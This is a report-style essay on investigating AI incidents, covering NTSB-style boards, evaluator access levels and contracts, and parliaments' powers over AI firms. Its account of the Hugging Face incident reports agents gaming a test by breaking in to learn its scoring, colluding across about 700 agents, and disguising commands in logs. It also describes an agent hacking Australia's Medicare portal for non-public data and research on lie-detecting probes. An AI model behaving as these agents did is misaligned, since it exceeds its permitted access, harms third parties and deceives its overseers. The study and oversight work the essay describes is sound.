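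After a plane crash, the NTSB's lead investigator invites organisations that can provide technical help to become "parties" to the investigation. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, takes part by right. A party may not send lawyers or insurers. Its engineers join groups, each led by an NTSB employee, that study subjects such as the engines or maintenance. The engineers help collect evidence and check the factual reports for errors.

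The parties do not take part in the analysis. They can submit proposed conclusions, but NTSB staff draft the report and the five members vote on the probable cause. The board then recommends changes but cannot impose them.

The system gives the board access to engineers who know how the aircraft works, and it gives the manufacturer early warning of a dangerous fault. But those engineers work for a company that may be sued over the crash. In a study published in 2000, the RAND Corporation warned that this conflict of interest could compromise an investigation.

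The board can punish parties that abuse their position. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in California because the company had publicly discussed the possible cause, although Tesla said it had chosen to leave. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to the evidence about a panel that had blown off an airliner in flight, after Boeing gave reporters information that the board had not released. The board had also struggled to find out who had worked on the panel, because Boeing had no record of the job, and neither a subpoena nor a cooperative engineer could produce one.

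Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. This bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports. If the attorney general decides that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. These rules make it easier for a company to cooperate, though it could still be sued.

The board also helps Congress use its findings. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, it issued 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations. NTSB (2026) described advising House committee leaders on a bill to carry out the recommendations. But the board's independence is less secure than it once seemed. President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

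### Proposals for an AI accident board

The United States has already tried a similar body for cyberattacks. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order after the SolarWinds hack, as Herr (2024) told the Senate. Its members were officials and private experts who kept their other jobs, and it had no subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated with a board review that concluded in 2024 that the company's poor security culture had helped Chinese hackers read American officials' email.

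The Department of Homeland Security drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) to give the board a firmer legal basis. Rob Silvers, a department official, asked for subpoena power but expected the board to need it rarely, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*. At a Senate hearing, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, supported the idea because companies may have profits to protect, while another witness opposed it (The Washington Times, 2024). Congress never passed the bill. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2025), senators urged the department to appoint new members.

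Proposals for an AI version differ most over who would control it and whether it could compel evidence. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would have the commerce secretary establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The secretary and other officials would choose its members, so an administration that wanted to avoid a finding would have a large say in who investigated.

Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create a body closer to the NTSB. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three from one party. It would have subpoena power and its own engineers and forensic experts, and would not assign legal fault. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board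 would have to publish its findings and would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses. But it would mainly investigate cyber incidents, so it might have no case to open if a firm hid a bad result from a weapons test.

In November, Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the department that removed the earlier board's members. The new board's members would vote on whether to open each investigation (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* mentions rules on access to information but no subpoena power.

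Researchers also disagree about whether investigators should be able to order changes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving a government agency the information it needs to find the cause of an incident and the authority to make AI firms improve their security. *Beyond Training* (2026) favours separating investigators from regulators, as aviation does, because firms may otherwise suppress reports and regulators may politicise them. Separation seems wiser for a new board that depends on engineers speaking freely, though Congress or a regulator would then have to act on the board's findings.

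### Objections to an AI board

A permanent board would be expensive because it would have to employ skilled people even between accidents. The NTSB spends the vast majority of its budget on its workforce, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, but it is leading or supporting more than 1,000 domestic investigations. An AI board would probably have far fewer cases and would have to compete for staff with firms that pay much more. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) suggests mixing full-time and part-time members, with public rules on conflicts of interest. The party system could also help, since OpenAI's engineers could run tests designed by the board's staff.

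The investigators would need unusually deep access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, one of the groups that examined the Hugging Face attack, wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that firms should keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used.

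After a plane crash, investigators can take the flight recorder away. An AI firm's equivalent is the logs on its own computers, which the AI may have tampered with. MeriTalk reports that in the Hugging Face incident, about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated included places where agents had disguised which commands they ran. An AI investigation board would need copies of the logs from more than one system, along with any victim's records.

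Publishing all the evidence would be dangerous if it included a working method of attack or a model's training secrets. As with the White House framework, a committee could see the sensitive details in private, while the board could publish the date managers learned of a problem and the safeguard that failed.

Criminal investigations are harder to accommodate. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, investigators may not know for weeks whether anyone intended it, and until then they could not use the NTSB's rule about deliberate crimes to decide who should lead. Even if a board promised not to assign fault, prosecutors could still ask the firm for the same logs, and an engineer who feared prosecution could refuse to testify. Congress could require the first agency on the scene to preserve a copy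 of the logs for the other, and let the board interview employees who are not suspects while the criminal case continues.

Unless the current Congress passes Markey's and Luttrell's bills before it ends in January, they will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. A committee leader who wants technical help before then can write to the GAO.

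## Outside investigators inside AI firms

A few small private groups that test frontier AI models can already provide some of the technical help that Congress lacks. Most are nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A committee that wants to rely on their findings needs to know what a firm let them examine and whether the firm could change what they published.

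### What each kind of access can show

The simplest arrangement is black-box access, in which evaluators send a model questions and read its answers but cannot examine its internals. This works well for proving that a model can do something, such as write working attack code. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access can leave dangerous abilities undetected for this reason.

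A firm can make black-box tests more informative without giving evaluators access to the model's internals. It can switch off the filters or supply a helpful-only version that does not refuse. It can also let evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps them judge whether a model that failed a test lacked the ability to pass or was holding back.

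Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. An evaluator who asks the same question 100 times will probably miss an answer that the model gives once in a thousand. With the probabilities, the evaluator can work out how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Charnock and colleagues also count some fine-tuning as grey-box access. Evaluators train the model further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that its safety training had suppressed. The result shows what the model could do if someone retrained it, which matters most when customers can retrain it themselves. It is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

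With white-box access, evaluators can see and alter everything that happens inside the model as it runs. They can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or interfere with the model to see whether a hidden behaviour emerges. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a secret objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

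Firms fear that deeper access will help someone steal a model or work out how they built it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise that lets evaluators run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and some of its design.

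None of these methods can show when a manager learned of a danger. For that, investigators need what Casper, Ezell and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the firm developed and used the model. This includes training data, source code and the results of internal tests. Instead of the records, firms sometimes offer a brief assurance that an evaluator can quote but not check. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR in one earlier evaluation that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Interviews with staff help, because an employee may mention a test or a meeting that the evaluator would not have known to ask about.

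### How much time, and how much of the company

Outside evaluators need enough time to make use of their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. However, longer evaluations may delay a release, and the firm may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators have tested something the public never gets.

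Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a small update to an existing model. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, is for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for the biggest jumps in ability or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The levels are meant to help define "appropriate" access, which is required but not explained in the European code.

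A thorough test of one model can still mislead people about the company. A firm may protect its public product well but leave its research computers open to thieves, who could steal the model and use it without any of its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its internal systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

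| Level | Typical length | What the auditors get | When it might be feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents and interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals, samples of logs, records of past incidents and interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026 |
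| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, several independent audit teams and inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and say the leading developers should soon meet AAL-2. At both levels the auditors depend on the company to tell the truth, so they may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. AAL-3 begins to address deception, and AAL-4 aims to rule it out. A committee that already suspects a firm of lying therefore needs a kind of audit that nobody can yet perform. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know the practical difficulties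 well, but their employers would also gain from a larger market for audits.

### What extra access buys

Evaluators usually ask for more access, and firms usually resist. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much the extra access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the model's internals the probe could access, how many queries or examples it had, and how large it was.

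The first job was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and tested how closely the probes could estimate those gaps. With large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

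An auditor measuring a gap in a model's approval rates mainly needs more of the model's outputs, because the gap is a fact about those outputs. Suppose a model approves 60% of loan applications from one group and 50% from the other. If the auditor submits 50 applications from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 50), or about 0.10, which is as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 applications from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.01.

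Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In the second experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the substitution. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with access only to the model's final yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score and all its internal layers raised the probe's score by about 0.19 on average.

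The third experiment tested whether probes could distinguish lies from honest replies in four openly available language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. The probes were scored on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals, they scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. For this task, a firm could have given auditors most of what they needed by sharing a small part of the model's internals.

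But the researchers had trained the probes only on lies the model was instructed to tell. On other types of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. Someone investigating a real incident will rarely have thousands of similar labelled lies to train probes on. Goyal and colleagues also caution that three tasks cannot represent every audit. Their results do support deciding what an audit must find out before arguing over access. A firm might reasonably offer more queries in place of its model's internals for a fairness audit, but more queries alone will not help an auditor find out whether the firm is doctoring its answers.

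### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators studied the Hugging Face attack, a serious incident, from inside OpenAI, the firm responsible. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood sent Ryan Greenblatt. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

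OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

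The agreement left out much of what Congress wanted to know. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The question of a pattern became more important in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The METR and Redwood report is too narrow to confirm or refute that figure.

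Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research system. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of records. Their access does not fit neatly on the scale Brundage and colleagues proposed. Even an AAL-1 audit would normally let auditors query the model, but few such audits would give them so many complete records of a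 model misbehaving.

### What the investigators could establish

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

The agents' written reasoning helped explain why they attacked Hugging Face. A security log could have recorded the break-in without showing their motives. The test asked them to break into software by a specified route, and its designers estimate that this was impossible in 30% to 40% of the tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, and less to steal the answers. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their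 task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough evidence. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete. By the end of the third visit, OpenAI had supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board.

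The three then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the actual activity. Comparing two sets of records meant they did not have to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were complete.

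Both sets still came from OpenAI's computers, which was a weakness. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out. The commands that agents had disguised in some transcripts looked like small experiments.

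### Reading with AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text a language model processes). Three people could not read them in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had taken part in the attack. It searched the records, sorted messages into categories and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Some of that analysis was wrong. One AI assistant missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. In one case an assistant failed to say clearly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and a second assistant suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

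The investigators looked for errors by hand but admitted that they had to defer substantially to the AI. They found no example of it lying to them but could not rule out that it had. METR had reason to be wary because its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered four firms, had found that AI agents had much worse judgment and reliability than human experts, and often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

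METR defends the method by arguing that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. That is probably true, but OpenAI had a lot of influence over how much time was available. A longer visit would have let people read more of the transcripts themselves. A model from another developer could have checked some of the work, though OpenAI would have had to give that model access to confidential records.

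Some findings depend on the AI assistants more than others do. A person can check the dates of messages and the number of agents fairly easily. Claims about what most agents were trying to achieve are much harder to check, because the assistants chose many of the examples that the investigators read.

### Who controlled the report

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty of these quotations to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

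The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where indicated. The indicated removals include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model, and Senator Josh Hawley later complained about their absence. Information about the training might help explain why the agents were so persistent, but it might also show a competitor how to build a similar system.

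OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they admitted that they knew a damaging report might discourage AI firms from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this knowledge affected some of their judgments about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was still under way, answering their questions and supplying more data on request, and called the arrangement a strong precedent.

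Critics answered that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. Some objected to calling the investigation independent, since OpenAI could edit the result and decline to invite the same people again. OpenAI's comments affected how the report presented its conclusions, which went beyond the factual checking that the National Transportation Safety Board allows manufacturers.

The admission is a reason to trust some parts of the report more than others. Investigators who wanted to keep OpenAI's goodwill could easily have softened their description of how alarming the agents' behaviour was. They are less likely to have changed the number of agents or the order of events, because OpenAI's own records would contradict them. The critics are right that the report falls well short of an independent inquiry, but without it the public would have had little besides OpenAI's account of what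 its agents were thinking.

The investigation also created new evidence that Congress could request. A committee now knows that OpenAI holds a private report with more than 100 quotations, along with the transcripts behind it, so it could name these documents precisely in a subpoena.

### The September pledges and the October dispute

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI firms embed evaluators for long periods and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, leading AI companies signed President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that included independent evaluation without explaining how it should work.

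Both firms had also promised to let evaluators speak freely. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October the firms were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

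The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removed confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

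The firms are legitimately worried about people who move between competitors. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one firm from working at another at the same time. Watching the teams would protect secrets but could discourage staff from speaking openly. Barring simultaneous work could leave evaluators short of people, since few have the necessary skills.

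A finding can also depend on confidential information. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that the secrets a firm considers most valuable may overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. An evaluator who has to leave out the evidence can still publish the conclusion, but readers have to take it on trust.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have, at a minimum, independent control over findings, broad access to the firms and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

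Money can create a similar dependence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody had settled who would pay for the evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties to AI firms and to wait before moving between a firm and an auditor. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a firm cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor, and a separate body to check the auditors' work.

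### Employees who talk to evaluators

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who told an evaluator something without permission might also have broken a confidentiality rule. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without knowing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed.

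Either way, the dismissals could mean that evaluators learn less from interviews, even if their contracts promised access to staff. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is in dispute with OpenAI, but even employees who disagree with him may reasonably hesitate to mention a troubling result if they are unsure which conversations the company permits.

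### What the latest contracts allow

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups for the first phase of its embedded evaluations. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of how models behave after their main training. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

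Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It will place six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI will give Apollo selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of flagged behaviour and access to researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of groups but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI instead gives each group the access it considers necessary for a particular evaluation. Employee-level access would let evaluators come across problems they had not planned to look for. With selected access, they depend more on the firm to know where problems might be.

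Anthropic has given six METR researchers access closer to what Amodei proposed. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

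These contracts give evaluators more freedom to publish than METR and Redwood had in August.

| Arrangement | People and access | What the firm may remove | What the evaluators may say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Three people for six days | Any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms | Whether any important removals remain unexplained |
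| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected access | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to an employee's | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | What kind of material is missing, and whether METR thinks the removal was justified |

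METR is so far the only group in the top one of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. In the lowest tier, groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological safety, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. "Independent evaluation" can therefore mean different things within the same company, and a committee that receives an evaluator's report should ask which tier the evaluator was in.

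After an accident, the exception for legally privileged material could cover the analysis from an internal investigation run by lawyers. METR could say that Anthropic had removed privileged material, but could not reveal the material itself.

Apollo's contract bars it from publishing information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over whether its employees' evidence is published. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and to explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

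A committee could use such a statement to decide which subject to raise with OpenAI, then question employees about it under oath. If Apollo's team began work soon after the agreement, its four months will end around March 2027, and the new committee chairs should be able to issue subpoenas by then.

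## Parliaments facing firms based abroad

Most leading AI firms are based in the United States, where Congress can subpoena their executives. A parliament elsewhere can issue a similar order, but its officers cannot deliver it in the United States or punish anyone there for ignoring it. The treaties under which countries collect evidence for one another generally cover lawsuits and criminal cases, not parliamentary inquiries.

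A parliament can order a firm's local subsidiary to produce documents, but the subsidiary may employ only sales and policy staff while the parent company keeps the records. It can also wait for an executive to visit the country and demand evidence then, or try to deter a refusal with the threat of bad publicity or tougher rules for selling there. Several parliaments can question a company together, which draws more attention to the company's absence if it doesn't attend.

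### Britain and the Six4Three papers

The House of Commons gives its select committees, which scrutinise government departments, the power to "send for persons, papers and records". They can summon almost anyone in the United Kingdom, but the penalties for refusing have fallen out of use. The Commons last imprisoned someone for contempt in 1880 and last fined someone in 1666. In 2018 Dominic Cummings refused to give evidence about the Brexit campaign he had directed. The Commons admonished him in April 2019, and three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed making it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse.

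Committees therefore rely mostly on the embarrassment of refusing. This worked on the media owner Rupert Murdoch, an American citizen, in July 2011, during a phone-hacking scandal at his British newspapers. He first said he could not attend, but agreed after a committee summoned him, and testified within days.

Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg resisted for much longer. In March 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Damian Collins, the Conservative chair of the Commons committee on digital and media policy, asked Zuckerberg to testify. Facebook sent its chief technology officer instead, and the committee complained that he had left dozens of questions unanswered. Collins warned that the committee would formally summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered the UK.

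On 27 November, members of eight other parliaments joined Collins's committee for a hearing in London. Zuckerberg again declined to attend, and Facebook sent a policy executive. The joint hearing brought more publicity but no extra legal power, since none of the nine parliaments could compel Zuckerberg to testify while he was in the United States. When a similar group met in Ottawa in May 2019, he ignored a Canadian summons.

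By the time of the London hearing, Collins had obtained some of Facebook's internal papers from Ted Kramer, the founder of a small American software company called Six4Three. The company had made an app that found photographs of a user's friends in swimwear. The app stopped working when Facebook restricted developers' access to friends' data, and Six4Three sued Facebook in California. Through the lawsuit it obtained copies of internal Facebook documents, which the court had sealed. In November 2018 Kramer came to London on business with the files available on his laptop.

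The committee ordered Kramer to hand over the documents, and he resisted because of the California court's order. The serjeant at arms, the official who enforces the Commons' orders, then went to Kramer's hotel with a final warning and a two-hour deadline. When the deadline passed, officials escorted him to Parliament and told him he risked a fine or imprisonment. He later told the California court that he had panicked, looked for relevant files on his laptop and copied them onto a USB stick for Collins.

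Facebook asked the committee to return the papers. Collins refused, and on 5 December the committee published about 250 pages under parliamentary privilege, which prevents courts from penalising what Parliament does in its proceedings. The privilege did not protect Kramer in California, where the judge ordered him to surrender his laptop for forensic examination, so a visiting witness may face a greater risk from a court at home than from the committee.

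The papers showed that Facebook had let some companies, including Airbnb, Lyft and Netflix, keep special access to data about users' friends after restricting it for most developers. Executives had discussed linking access to how much a developer spent on advertising. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in 2013, Zuckerberg approved cutting off Vine's access to Facebook's friend data. Staff had also discussed how to collect Android users' call and text records without drawing attention to the change. The committee no longer had to depend on executives' recollections, because it had messages written at the time.

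Facebook objected that Six4Three had chosen the papers to support its lawsuit and that they lacked context. The objection was fair for at least one of them. At the November hearing, Collins had cited an engineer's message about Russian internet addresses extracting large amounts of data. Facebook then released later messages in which its engineers said they had found no specific Russian activity. The papers were strongest on how Facebook treated developers, the subject of Six4Three's case, but they could not replace testimony about Cambridge Analytica.

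### The European Parliament and Amazon

The European Parliament has less power over witnesses than the House of Commons. It can set up a committee of inquiry to investigate alleged breaches of EU law or failures to apply it properly. Under rules agreed in 1995, such a committee can ask EU institutions and national governments to send officials and documents, but it can only invite private companies to give evidence. In 2012 the parliament proposed letting these committees summon witnesses and having member states penalise those who refused. The change needed the consent of the national governments and the European Commission, and the parliament did not get it.

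An invitation can still produce useful evidence. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, sent a senior lawyer to a committee of inquiry in June 2022. He said that at least five EU countries had used Pegasus, but he declined to answer many other questions.

Zuckerberg also accepted an invitation to Brussels in May 2018, three days before a major EU privacy law took effect. Facebook had hundreds of millions of European users and good reason to seem cooperative. But the party leaders asked all their questions before Zuckerberg answered any, so he could choose which ones to address. A committee that cannot compel a witness may have to accept a format that lets the witness easily avoid the hardest questions.

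Amazon declined to attend a hearing of the European Parliament's employment committee in May 2021 and another in January 2024 about conditions in its warehouses. It also refused to receive members who wanted to visit sites in Germany and Poland in December 2023. Amazon called the January hearing one-sided and said it had offered other opportunities to visit.

The European Parliament could not fine Amazon, but it controlled who entered its buildings. Committee members argued that Amazon should not be free to lobby them while refusing to answer their questions. In February 2024 the quaestors, the members who handle the parliament's internal administration, withdrew the passes of 14 Amazon lobbyists. The parliament had also withdrawn passes from Monsanto's lobbyists in 2017 because the chemicals company refused to attend a hearing.

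The ban made lobbying less convenient but did not stop it. Amazon's staff could still meet members elsewhere, and trade associations and consultants who represented the company had their own passes. The employment committee had not questioned Amazon by the time the parliament's term ended in the summer of 2024.

France's data protection authority had learned much more by inspecting the company. In January 2024 it announced a €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse business for monitoring workers too closely. Its investigators had found that workers' scanners recorded interruptions of ten minutes or more and flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon disputed the findings. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission likewise has powers over AI firms that the parliament's committees lack.

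### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's Parliament can punish contempt by jailing a person for up to six months or fining a company up to A$25,000. The fine would do little to deter a firm the size of OpenAI, and the threat of jail matters only to people who are in Australia or expect to go there. An earlier Senate inquiry complained that global technology firms were not open enough about their models and their use of Australian training data, according to TechRepublic (2024).

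Both houses created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The government did not yet know that, two months earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that published statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing its past tests and training runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed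 Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.

Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay. The breach went unreported for 83 days, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of them. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This does not show that Altman knew about the breach then.

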